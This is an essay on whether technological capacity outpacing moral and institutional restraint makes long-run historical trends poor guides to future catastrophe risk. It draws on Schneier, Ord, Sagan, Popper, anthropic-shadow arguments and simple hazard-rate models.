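# Whether gaps between technological capacity and moral development make historical trends unreliable guides to the future

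## The claim and the terms it uses

Human life has improved by many long-run measures. People live longer, and some kinds of violence have become rarer. Writers who draw hope from these trends expect them to continue, at least roughly. A recurring objection is that people's power to destroy, or to change the world at scale, grows faster than the morals and institutions that restrain it. If so, the trends could remain good until just before a disaster.

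*Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (Schneier, 2017) replies to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over the long term. Bruce Schneier, who writes on security, accepts the decline but objects that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology. He worries about the most extreme person with the most extreme technology, whose power to do damage grows with every improvement in weapons and malware. He takes Pinker's trend to be roughly linear over long periods and says that this destructive power seems to grow exponentially, though he offers no data for the curve. On this view, optimism about the future depends on the two trends not crossing.

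Both men could be right about the past. A population can become less violent on average while its most dangerous member becomes far more dangerous, so a decline in average violence is poor evidence about how much harm that person could do.

Schneier bets against Pinker because of the number of people involved. Once a technology lets one member of a group destroy the whole group, everyone's safety depends on the worst member, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who tries. Global connections have expanded the group to everyone on Earth, so the greatest danger comes from the least controlled person in the least controlled country. He expects that a hobbyist will eventually be able to set off a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus, and he doubts that even a police state could prevent it. He concedes that nothing of the kind has happened yet and that Pinker is right to be sceptical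 of old doomsday predictions, but he replies that with exponential curves "it's hard to predict the future from the past".

That answer doesn't work as it stands, because a quantity that doubles at a steady rate is one of the easier things to extrapolate. But people count deaths, while Schneier thinks destructive power is growing exponentially. Destructive power can double many times without affecting the casualty figures, because nobody has used it or because it still falls short of some threshold. It is also unclear what it would mean for a line measuring morality to cross a line measuring firepower, since the two have different units. Some definitions help with that.

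### Terms

Imagine a town that gets its first cars.

- *Technological capacity* is the largest effect, good or bad, that people can produce with the tools they have, and how many people can produce it. A car can get a patient to hospital in ten minutes, and it can kill a family at a bus stop. The town's capacity rises when engines get stronger. It rises again when more people learn to drive.
- *Moral development* is change for the better in whom people care about, what they are motivated to do and what they refuse to do. Drivers come to see drinking before a drive as shameful, where their parents found it funny.
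- *Institutional development* is change for the better in the laws, treaties, agencies and customs that restrain or direct the use of power. The town brings in driving tests and speed limits, and hires someone to enforce them.
- A *trend* is a lasting pattern of change in one direction. Road deaths per mile driven fall for thirty years.
- *Extrapolation* is forecasting by assuming that a past pattern will continue. The local insurer does it when she sets next year's premiums slightly below this year's.
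- A *discontinuity* is a change much larger or faster than the earlier pattern would lead one to expect. One night a tanker of chlorine overturns outside a full theatre, and more people die than in all thirty years of crashes.

Moral and institutional development are separate because each can partly substitute for the other. Good policing may make selfish drivers behave well, but kind drivers will still collide at a junction without traffic lights.

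*The gap* is the shortfall of moral and institutional development relative to what existing capacity requires. This definition solves the problem of units, since it compares the restraint people have with the restraint they would need, say to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below some level they could accept. The gap can therefore widen while morals improve. The town's drivers, for example, were more careful than ever in the year the tankers arrived. However, somebody has to decide what capacity "requires", and people who disagree about acceptable risk will disagree about whether there is a gap at all.

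### The argument step by step

With those terms, the gap argument runs as follows.

1. Outcomes depend on capacity and restraint together, where restraint covers both morals and institutions.
2. Capacity grows faster than restraint.
3. The past record comes from a time of lower capacity.
4. So the record does not represent the future, and extrapolating from it is unsafe.

Few people would deny that outcomes depend on both capacity and restraint, but the premise omits that capacity also protects people. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who firmly believed in the gap, wrote that the technologies that threaten humanity and the means of getting round those threats come from the same source, and that neither is ahead (Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*). The philosopher Toby Ord, who also believes in the gap, told Andy Fitch in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog that technology's benefits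 have so far greatly exceeded the everyday risks that came with it, and pointed to the long rise in life expectancy and income. Somebody could therefore grant that morals are stagnant and still expect vaccines, sensors and safer designs to limit the harm.

The claim that technological capacity grows faster than morality is the most open to challenge, because there is no agreed measure of moral growth and so the claim is hard to test directly. But the argument can rest on a weaker claim, that moral restraint falls short of what technological capacity now requires, however fast each developed.

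Technological capacity was clearly lower in the past, but it is less clear how that affects the value of the historical record. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (Ord, 2020) gives a useful contrast. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. If those hazards had carried even a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving this long would be roughly one in 500 million (0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times). A long record under steady conditions is therefore good evidence that the natural risk is small.

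Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Ord puts the risk of humanity "ending its story" at about 1 per cent for the last century and about one in six for this one. If the risk since 1945 had been constant at the lower rate, humanity would have had a 99 per cent chance of surviving until now. At the higher rate, the chance would have been 86 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.15 to 1, which is very weak evidence. In the interview with Fitch, Ord makes the same point about technology in general, saying that there have been too few generations of rapid progress for anyone to know what its once-a-century events look like.

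A defender of extrapolation can reasonably reply that technological capacity was rising throughout the historical record. Over the same centuries in which Pinker finds violence declining, people went from crossbows to artillery to bombers. The trend held despite that growth in capacity, so the defender can ask why the next increase should be different.

Sagan and Ord both answer that technology has crossed a threshold. Before 1945 no tool could plausibly have ended humanity, so every failure of restraint left survivors who could learn from it. Ord stresses that we can't learn by trial and error from an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This seems right about such catastrophes. The gap argument is often applied to trends in murder and in wars between small states as well, but it is a much weaker reason to distrust those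 trends, because people can still learn from their mistakes.

### Three different conclusions

Suppose the premises hold. Writers draw at least three conclusions from them, often in the same paragraph, and each needs its own evidence.

One version of the claim is that the trend will reverse. Ord comes close to this in *The Precipice* (2020) when he calls the present situation unsustainable and writes that humanity will either act decisively over the next few centuries or, in all likelihood, lose its potential forever. His reasoning is that risk accumulates. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16 per cent. But this conclusion depends on the risk staying that high, and anyone who drops the condition has to show that people will fail to reduce the risk. The premises don't establish that, because they concern how fast restraint has grown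 so far, and people might develop it faster if they were frightened.

A more modest conclusion is that the range of possible outcomes widens. Sagan drew it when discussing J. Richard Gott III, a Princeton astrophysicist who had tried to estimate humanity's remaining lifespan from its age alone. Gott assumed that the present is not a special time and, by Sagan's report, arrived at a lower limit of 12 years and an upper limit of 8 million, each at 97.5 per cent confidence. Sagan objected that the present is special because people have only now acquired the means to wipe themselves out and to settle other worlds. He did not claim to know which would matter more, but he inferred that "the worst is worse, and the best better", so the margin of error grows in both directions.

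A wider range of possible outcomes can leave the most likely one unchanged, which is probably why the two sides so often talk past each other. Suppose a cause of death kills 100 people a year and is falling by 2 per cent annually, but there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills a million. The most likely figure for next year is still 98. The expected figure, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is about 10,000. There is also a 60 per cent chance that fifty years pass without the accident, and throughout that time the person extrapolating the trend will seem to be right.

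Anyone who accepts the argument's opening premise should resist the remaining conclusion, that the trend is useless for forecasting, though Schneier's remark about exponential curves leans toward it. If outcomes depend on both capacity and restraint, forecasters need evidence about both, and a long decline in cruelty is evidence about restraint. That evidence is imperfect, since people may also behave better because they are richer or better policed.

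The wider range needs the least evidence of the three. It requires only that some new and very bad (or very good) outcome has become possible, with a probability too large to ignore, whereas reversal requires a forecast of how people will respond.

### What lags: custom, imagination, foresight or coordination

The modern form of the idea is about a century old, and the people who developed it disagreed about what was falling behind technology.

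In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, the American sociologist William Ogburn (1922) separated material culture (houses, machines, raw materials) from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and policies through which people adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and he called the delay before people adjust cultural lag. American forests were one of his examples. Clearing the land made sense while trees were plentiful and settlers few. Ogburn estimated that the country needed a serious conservation policy around the 1870s but did not begin one until after 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

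Ogburn's doctrine is mild compared with later ones, because his lags last for a number of years and then end. He did fear that they would pile up, since a larger stock of existing elements can be combined into more new inventions, as the Society for the History of Technology explains in *William Fielding Ogburn*. He also had a different worry. In the last part of his book, according to a review titled *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, he asks whether culture has outrun humanity's unchanging biological nature. Laws can catch up with machines, but if human biology is what lags, it may never catch up. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics later attacked cultural lag as subjective, and that the concept declined except for a brief revival that came with atomic power. Their complaint also applies to the gap between technological capacity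 and moral development, because somebody has to say what proper adjustment would be.

The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders argued that it is imagination that lags behind technology. His main work appeared in German in 1956 and was only recently translated into English in full, as *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). He called the lag the *prometheisches Gefälle*, which is translated as the Promethean gap, differential or discrepancy. It means that humans are "increasingly out of sync with the world of products they use", as translated by Grelz (2025) in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*. Anders held that early in civilisation people could imagine more than they could do, and that the reverse is now true. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, lists related gaps that Anders named, including those between doing and feeling and between knowledge and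 conscience. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, shows that the atomic bomb is the extreme case, because one person can press a button and nobody can picture or mourn what follows.

As a remedy, Anders wanted people to exercise what he called moral fantasy, deliberately stretching their imagination and feeling to fit the scale of what people can do. He thought a new authority imposed from above would widen the gap by taking decisions further out of human hands. Ogburn would have prescribed better laws, but in Anders's view a person could obey every one of them and still fail to grasp what their actions could lead to.

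Sagan wrote that humanity had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and the surrounding passage makes clear that by wisdom he largely meant consideration and foresight. He supported the claim with the dates of inventions and of later discoveries about their effects. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, in the 1920s and 1930s, but researchers discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and by Sagan's account scientists did not understand the global consequences of using them until 1983. Neither example depends on anyone being wicked, since in both cases people built the technology decades before they understood its effects.

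Sagan also considered asteroid deflection, a case where foresight was available. Any technology that can push a threatening asteroid off course can also push a harmless one into the Earth. He put the chance that an impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand, and thought it more likely that deflection technology would fall into the wrong hands. Because he saw misuse as the nearer risk, he proposed waiting decades, probably centuries, to develop the technology while people rebuilt their political institutions. In this version of the gap argument, a capacity is held back until people have the restraint to use it safely. He thought this was feasible because people have made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had called impossible.

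Ord, crediting Sagan, writes that power has grown exponentially and wisdom "only falteringly, if at all", and that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight" (Ord). Coordination is the important addition to Sagan's list, because even thoughtful, well-informed and decent governments could fail to restrain a dangerous technology if each expected the others to go ahead. So Ord puts much of his hope in institutions, and suggested to Fitch that legislatures might reserve seats for ombudspersons who speak for future generations. Other writers, including Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, locate the lag in moral psychology itself.

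One of these claims can be true while another is false, and different evidence bears on each. With chlorofluorocarbons, foresight took about four or five decades, while coordination on a ban took only fifteen years by Sagan's dates. Someone who thinks custom lags should measure the delay between an invention and the laws that fit it, as Ogburn did. Someone who follows Anders needs evidence from psychology on whether people can feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. A good part of the lag that Ogburn, Sagan and Ord describe could close without anyone becoming kinder, although people usually present the whole dispute as technology against morality.

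## When a past trend supports a forecast

People safely extrapolate from past trends every day, although the gap argument concludes that this is unsafe, whatever is said to lag behind technology. Each January, for example, a car insurer forecasts the year's accidents from past figures. This works because whatever has been making the roads safer (driving tests, better brakes, shame about drink-driving) is still at work, and because cars and drivers change little from one year to the next. If either condition fails, even thirty years of good figures may be of little use to her.

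### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicists for forgetting that trends depend on conditions. Historicists, in his sense, believe that history moves inexorably, according to laws, towards a fixed end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought they confused trends with laws. A law is universal and conditional: whenever X happens, Y follows. A trend is only a fact about what happened over a particular period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

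Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to notice. But in a passage that Farnam Street reprints, he held that a trend itself needs explaining, and that even an explained trend lasts only as long as "certain specific initial conditions" do. His example of overlooking those conditions was John Stuart Mill's belief in a general historical tendency towards a better and happier state. The gap argument is directed against a similar belief.

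Popper thought that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses centuries ahead had misled people about history. Astronomers combine laws with facts about where the Sun, Earth and Moon are now. This works over long periods because the solar system is isolated, repetitive and stationary, meaning that its underlying pattern doesn't change over time. Modern society has none of these properties. The insurer's town doesn't either, but she forecasts well enough because she looks only one year ahead. Whether a past trend supports a forecast depends on how quickly conditions change compared with how far ahead the forecast extends.

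Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories* recounts that material conditions changed so slowly in Aristotle's day that he saw no difference within a human lifetime, and he concluded that people had already discovered almost everything, many times over. On that view, people had also already met and survived every plausible danger, so no plausible danger could kill everyone.

Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that no society can scientifically predict what it will know later, since it would then know it already. In a 1957 preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he concluded that this rules out historical predictions only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence the outcome. He still allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

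Popper's argument is a problem for both optimists and pessimists. An optimist can't foresee the weapons that might end a long decline in war deaths, and a pessimist can't foresee new vaccines and sensors. Forecasters can still expect surprising discoveries without knowing what they will be, which supports forecasting a wider range of outcomes, though not a reversal of the trend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson objects that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. An optimist who relies on this objection would have to state such a law and the conditions under which it holds.

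### When the pattern breaks

Statisticians call it a structural break when the process that generates the figures changes at some date. Suppose road deaths in a town fall by 3 per cent a year until a motorway opens nearby and heavy lorries start coming down the high street. The earlier trend reflects only the traffic before the motorway opened. After a few years an insurer will have enough new figures to estimate a new trend, but on the day before the opening her figures contain no sign of the change. She would need other evidence, such as planning notices, to anticipate it.

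People can also break a trend by relying on it. For example, a constable directs traffic at a town's worst junction, and nobody has died there for ten years. A councillor concludes that the junction is safe and moves the constable elsewhere. Drivers who used to slow down for him stop doing so. In what economists now call the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when economic policy changes, so a pattern measured under the old policy isn't a reliable guide to what will happen under a new one.

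A long fall in war deaths could depend on alliances and treaties that people keep up because they still expect war. If people let these lapse because of the trend, they would help to end it. Gloomy forecasts can undermine themselves in the same way. A frightening prediction of more crime may lead a town council to post a second constable, and the prediction then fails because people believed it.

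### Which past to count

Anyone who forecasts from past frequencies has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it arises because any future event belongs to many classes.

A forecast for the next century depends on which past cases it uses. Someone who looks at moral progress since 1750, such as the abolition of legal slavery and votes for women, will expect more of the same. Someone who looks at new weapons since 1750 will see that armies used the machine gun, poison gas, the bomber and the atomic bomb in war, and will conclude that the next major weapon will probably be used too. Both records are accurate, but we can learn little from either about a weapon that could kill everyone. A narrower set of cases would resemble that future case more closely but contain fewer examples, and a set restricted to such weapons would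 have very few, all less than a century old.

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, lists "Historical Progress" among the arguments that human expansion into space would do more good than harm and "Historical Harms" among the arguments against, so the same history is used to support both sides. He notes that reference classes matter most when nobody knows the specific causes of past progress. The more people can reason about those causes, the less the historical record alone counts.

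Anthis also writes that past progress is consistent with future progress, stagnation or decline, especially for beings and issues unlike those of the past. This is true, but any record is consistent with more than one future. Even a thousand past sunrises don't guarantee another tomorrow. A forecaster needs to know how strongly the record supports one future over another.

His more specific counterarguments help with that. People often had non-moral incentives to behave better. For example, granting rights could enlarge the supply of labour. Most progress has concerned only a narrow range of the beings who may exist later. Survey answers about happiness in the United States have barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. And people may have reduced everyday harms in exchange for greater catastrophic risks, which is a smaller version of the gap argument.

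Anthis scored all the arguments himself and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. He advises strong skepticism about such estimates, which seems justified because the method of combining the scores can change whether the total is positive or negative.

### What moral progress so far can promise

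In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power will eventually reach an accurate view of what is good and feel significantly motivated to promote it. They accept that prevailing views have improved on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women, among other things, but consider this at best a weak argument for expecting such convergence.

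Modern people aren't independent judges of moral progress, because they got their values from the history they are judging. It is also trivially true that values have moved towards the ones people hold now. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity is approaching moral truth. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about behaviour, because whether the murder rate has fallen doesn't depend on the values of the people measuring it.

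They also doubt that the causes will last. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone otherwise, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. The values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they might not outlast an economy where advanced AI has made human labour worthless. Or countries may have conformed to one another to ease trade and avoid war. If any of these explanations is right, past progress gives no reason to expect more once circumstances change, which is Popper's point about trends.

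People tend to overlook regress. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who thinks a larger total of wellbeing is always better might even count smaller families as a loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. They admit that such examples are disputable.

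The best argument is that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. If self-advocacy drove much of the progress, progress should continue only where the victims can organise. Living people can protest against a weapon that threatens them, so there is some hope of restraint for their sake. There is much less hope of restraint for the sake of later generations, whose interests make up most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy.

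Forethought is also asking about a narrow target, a future that achieves most of the value it could. The hope that cruelty will keep declining requires far less historical evidence.

### The charge of a double standard

An optimist can object that people who believe in the gap expect technological capacity to keep growing because it has grown so far, yet refuse to expect the same of morality. If past trends are poor guides, that should apply to both. Popper's view strengthens this objection, because technology depends on new knowledge, which he thought nobody could predict.

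A past trend supports a forecast only if its causes are likely to continue, and technological and moral trends have different causes. Engineers can copy a published design and build on it, and competition between firms and armies rewards them for doing so. Each generation has to learn its morals again, and frightened people may abandon them. This gives some reason to trust the technological trend more. But institutions accumulate too, because a treaty or a court can outlive its founders, so the contrast with technology is weaker for restraint as a whole, which includes institutions, than for morals alone. An optimist can also defend a forecast of moral progress by showing that its causes are likely to continue.

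People who believe in the gap can also argue for it without extrapolating technology. Nuclear arsenals already exist, and people may lack the restraint they require even if nobody invents anything else. This fully answers the objection for nuclear weapons, but not for Schneier's example of a hobbyist with a printed virus, which is still a prediction.

Alternatively, believers in the gap can extrapolate both trends and still worry because, as Schneier argues, the danger comes from extremes. Suppose one person in 100 million would kill everyone given the chance, and 1,000 people have the means. Suppose also that the willing share halves every fifty years and the number with the means doubles every ten. The expected number of people who are both willing and able then rises from 0.00001 to about 0.66 after two centuries, even though the willing share has fallen by a factor of sixteen. I made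 up these rates for illustration, and if the willing share also halved every ten years, the expected number would never rise. The example also leaves out protection. It shows that believers in the gap can extrapolate both trends and worry without being inconsistent, but they still need evidence about the actual rates, which is hard to get.

Some people argue that a catastrophe would be irreversible while excessive caution would not. That is a reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, as people do when they insure a house, but it doesn't make the disaster any more likely.

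Another complaint is that the argument is circular. Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789, and nobody was at risk of extinction as a result. Anyone who counts his discovery as a step towards catastrophe does so because they already believe that nuclear weapons could cause one. They can't cite the discovery as evidence that technological progress has always been dangerous in this way. The same is true of every earlier advance whose only existential danger lies in what it later made possible.

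This seems right, and it should make people who believe in the gap more careful about what they infer from history. People have built things decades before they understood the effects, as in Sagan's example of refrigerants. But technology has never caused an existential catastrophe, so to show that one is possible, people have to study particular weapons and their effects, and argue that these differ in kind from what came before.

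### Whether a clean record can mislead

Someone who thinks technology has outpaced moral development may reply that the historical record could not contain an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be here to read it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no one to record them.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and people survive it with probability Q. Suppose P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 escape the catastrophe, and people survive it on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 9 per cent, have had a catastrophe, although the true chance of one was 50 per cent. Survivors who estimated the risk from that share would put it far too low.

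Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate how often observer-destroying catastrophes happen. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had gone further in *Nature* in 2005, arguing that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long can't even rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years. If so, Ord's argument from 2,000 centuries of human survival is doubtful.

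In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that the survival record is reliable after all. He imagines a supervolcano that erupts before each generation with unknown probability P, and life survives each eruption with known probability Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, wants to estimate P from the eruptions in the geological record.

Given that life has survived, the true eruption rate, P, is probably higher than the one Jack observes, because histories with fatal eruptions are missing. But life's long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel. If life survives each eruption with probability Q, the probability that it survived all k eruptions in n generations is Q to the power of k, regardless of P. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about P from his survival. His best estimate is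 k divided by n, just as if he were counting heads in a series of coin flips.

If 1,000 quiet planets each have a 1 per cent chance of a fatal eruption in each period, and 1,000 violent planets each have a 50 per cent chance, then after ten periods about 904 quiet planets and one violent planet will still have life. All the survivors will see a record with no eruptions, as Ćirković and colleagues would expect. But almost all of them will live on quiet planets, so someone who sees no past eruptions should bet that their planet is quiet. *Against Anthropic Shadow* contains a related argument that observers selected for a feature of their planet, such as a blue sky, may have biased estimates on average, even if the feature gives them no information beyond the historical record.

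My example assumes that both kinds of planet exist. Suppose instead that there are a great many planets, and either all are violent or all are quiet. Someone would then survive to see a clean record in either case, so it is less clear what that person learns from being alive. Thomas asks whether it matters that the number of observers depends on chance, and grants that there is a reason to worry about this, but not a good one. I think he has the stronger argument, at least where the alternatives both exist.

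The dispute matters little for the gap argument, because survival since 1945 was very weak evidence to begin with. It matters much more for asteroids and supervolcanoes, where the record is long. The effect is also strongest for events that leave no survivors. Survivors would have recorded a war that killed a third of humanity, and historians can study nuclear near misses.

### The time of perils

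Many people who believe in the gap are hopeful about what comes after it. Sagan imagined civilisations that set limits on their new powers and passed safely through a "time of perils". The hypothesis now known by that name is that the risk of existential catastrophe is high today and will fall greatly if humanity survives this period. Derek Parfit similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people act wisely over the next few centuries.

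The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 per cent per century forever, he argues, humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value. Preventing a catastrophe now then achieves little, because another will probably follow soon. Prevention has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny.

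Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a dangerous period in which the risk is 20 per cent per century. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 per cent per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century. If the period lasts two centuries but the risk then drops only to 1 per cent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

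So the hopeful view requires risk to soon fall at least a hundredfold. Yet its supporters think risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by their own reasoning, risk should rise. This is the same double standard, since they extrapolate the danger up to the present and then stop. To justify stopping, they need a reason to think that people will soon learn to manage what they invent.

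Sagan and Ord expect growing wisdom to reduce risk sharply, but Thorstad complains that they say little about what this wisdom consists of or why it should arrive in time. Bostrom suggested that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad doesn't find this unreasonable, but he thinks such trends are too moderate and familiar to reduce risk so sharply. Ord more ambitiously treats humanity as a collective agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if the average person didn't change.

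Thorstad points out that a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has a stake in their survival, so merging every country into one actor would multiply that stake by at most twenty. He considers this increase impressive but far short of what is needed. I doubt that it captures the main benefit of unity. Governments build dangerous weapons largely because they fear one another, and a united humanity would have no rival to arm against, so the risk of great-power war could fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Unity would do less to reduce the risk from a small group with a pathogen.

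His doubts about patience are harder to answer. Reforms such as commissioners and citizens' assemblies for future generations have drawn more attention to climate risks. But existential safety might require great sacrifices for the sake of people in the far future, and voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

Other writers expect safety to come from wealth or technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the risks pessimists fear most come from technology rather than consumption, and that each country will be tempted to leave the spending to others. Carl Shulman, quoted in the entry *Time of perils*, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries.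 His first reason is that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters. But Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks, so removing it would barely change the total. Thorstad makes the same reply to the hope that settling other planets will bring safety. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, but much less well against a pathogen that people could carry there.

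Thorstad argues that the arguments for a steep fall in risk are inconclusive, but he doesn't claim to show that risk will stay high. He leaves out the argument that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period. His challenge also applies only to people who think current risk is high, since someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent per century doesn't need a steep fall.

Evidence that wisdom has grown slowly supports the claim that it lags behind technology, but it also gives believers in this gap less reason to expect wisdom to catch up. They can answer that danger will make wisdom grow faster, as a bad crash can lead a town to install traffic lights at a junction. That argument depends on how frightened people and governments behave, so it needs evidence from cases in which a scare led to lasting restraint.

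## Mathematical models of destructive power and protection

Whether restraint can catch up in time depends on how fast it grows compared with the danger. In the simplest model, N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each does so in any given year with probability p. The hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is about Np when Np is small. If 1,000 people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the hazard rate is about one in a thousand per year.

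Technological capacity raises N, the number of people with the means to cause destruction, and moral development lowers p, the chance that any one of them will use it. Institutions can lower either. Restricting access to laboratories reduces N, and effective policing reduces p by deterring people who already have the means. Because the model multiplies N and p, it also avoids the problem with Schneier's trend lines, which had different units.

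### Fifty quiet years

In a purely illustrative example, the hazard starts at one in a million a year. N doubles every five years as equipment gets cheaper, and p halves every fifty as people become gentler, so the hazard doubles every 5.6 years. Over the first fifty years, the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.004, so a half-century without one is almost certain. Over a hundred years, the expected number is about 2.1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 12 per cent.

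People living in year 50 would learn almost nothing from their clean record. A constant hazard of one in a million a year gives fifty quiet years a probability of 99.995 per cent, while the true rates give 99.6 per cent. The record therefore favours the mistaken assumption of a constant hazard, by a ratio of 1.004 to 1. Under the true rates, there is still an 84 per cent chance that nothing has happened after eighty years.

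This result depends heavily on the rates. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected catastrophes, first 50 years | Expected catastrophes, next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| p halves every 10 years | 0.0004 | 0.014 |
| N stops growing after year 50 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Better defences halve the chance that an attempt succeeds every 10 years | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
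| p halves every 5 years, as fast as N doubles | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The past is a fair guide to the hazard only in the last row, where the process is stationary. With faster moral progress, a ceiling on N or better defences, the second half-century is between 4 and 32 times as dangerous as the first. It is still very likely to pass without a catastrophe, so someone who extrapolated from the first would probably be right. The timing of a ceiling also matters, because if N stopped growing only in year 90, the expected number of catastrophes over the century would still be 1.3.

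Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were constant, fifty years without one would be only weak evidence that the chance is low, as is survival since 1945. Fifty such years would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 per cent.

Nobody has measured N or p for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, but there are some data on smaller attacks. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They killed 9 people and injured 806, of whom 751 fell ill after a group contaminated salad bars in Oregon. Leigh concludes that the attackers lacked capability, since they kept trying with whatever tools they had. That suggests p isn't negligible for crimes of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about p for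 ending humanity, because many people who would poison a salad bar presumably don't want to kill everyone, themselves included.

### How long a civilisation lasts

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) applies nearly the same model to civilisations in general. E is the number of people, groups or governments that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them triggers it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Sotos assumes that they act independently, that the technology never fails and that its first use ends the civilisation, meaning that it can no longer communicate across space. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median lifespan is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

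Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median lifespan of at least 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending it would have to be at most 0.035 per cent. He expects biotechnology to raise E enormously, because germs copy themselves and spread without missiles or heavy industry.

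To estimate how far E could rise, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on "genetic techniques" published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He supposed that new discoveries might raise E to 10,000 and set P at one in ten million. The median lifespan is then about 700 years, but the chance of disaster within ten years is 1 per cent. If hospitals everywhere employed staff to write custom viruses for treating cancer, E might reach a million. P would then have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent.

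These figures hold E constant. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. Sotos warns against running this version of the model far into the future, because the number of dangerous people would eventually become absurdly large.

The number of authors comes from real data, although some people publish under more than one name. But Sotos had to assume that a civilisation-ending technique will exist and that people with this training could use it, and he admits that far fewer people engineer organisms today. He also chose P without any data. Since the predicted lifespan depends on E × P, making P ten times smaller makes it ten times longer. His forecast that human civilisation has a median of decades to centuries left is therefore no more reliable than his guess about P.

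Sotos argues that letting P vary around its average would only shorten the lifespan. That is right if some people are known to be more dangerous than others, but not if the average itself is uncertain. For example, if the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or zero, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving rises to 57 per cent.

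Sotos also leaves out the effect of near misses on behaviour, so people in his model never become more careful after one. Nor does his model let a civilisation recover from a catastrophe. He describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which each attack kills about half the population and the survivors multiply again. Civilisations in Cooper's model lasted 8,000 years on average.

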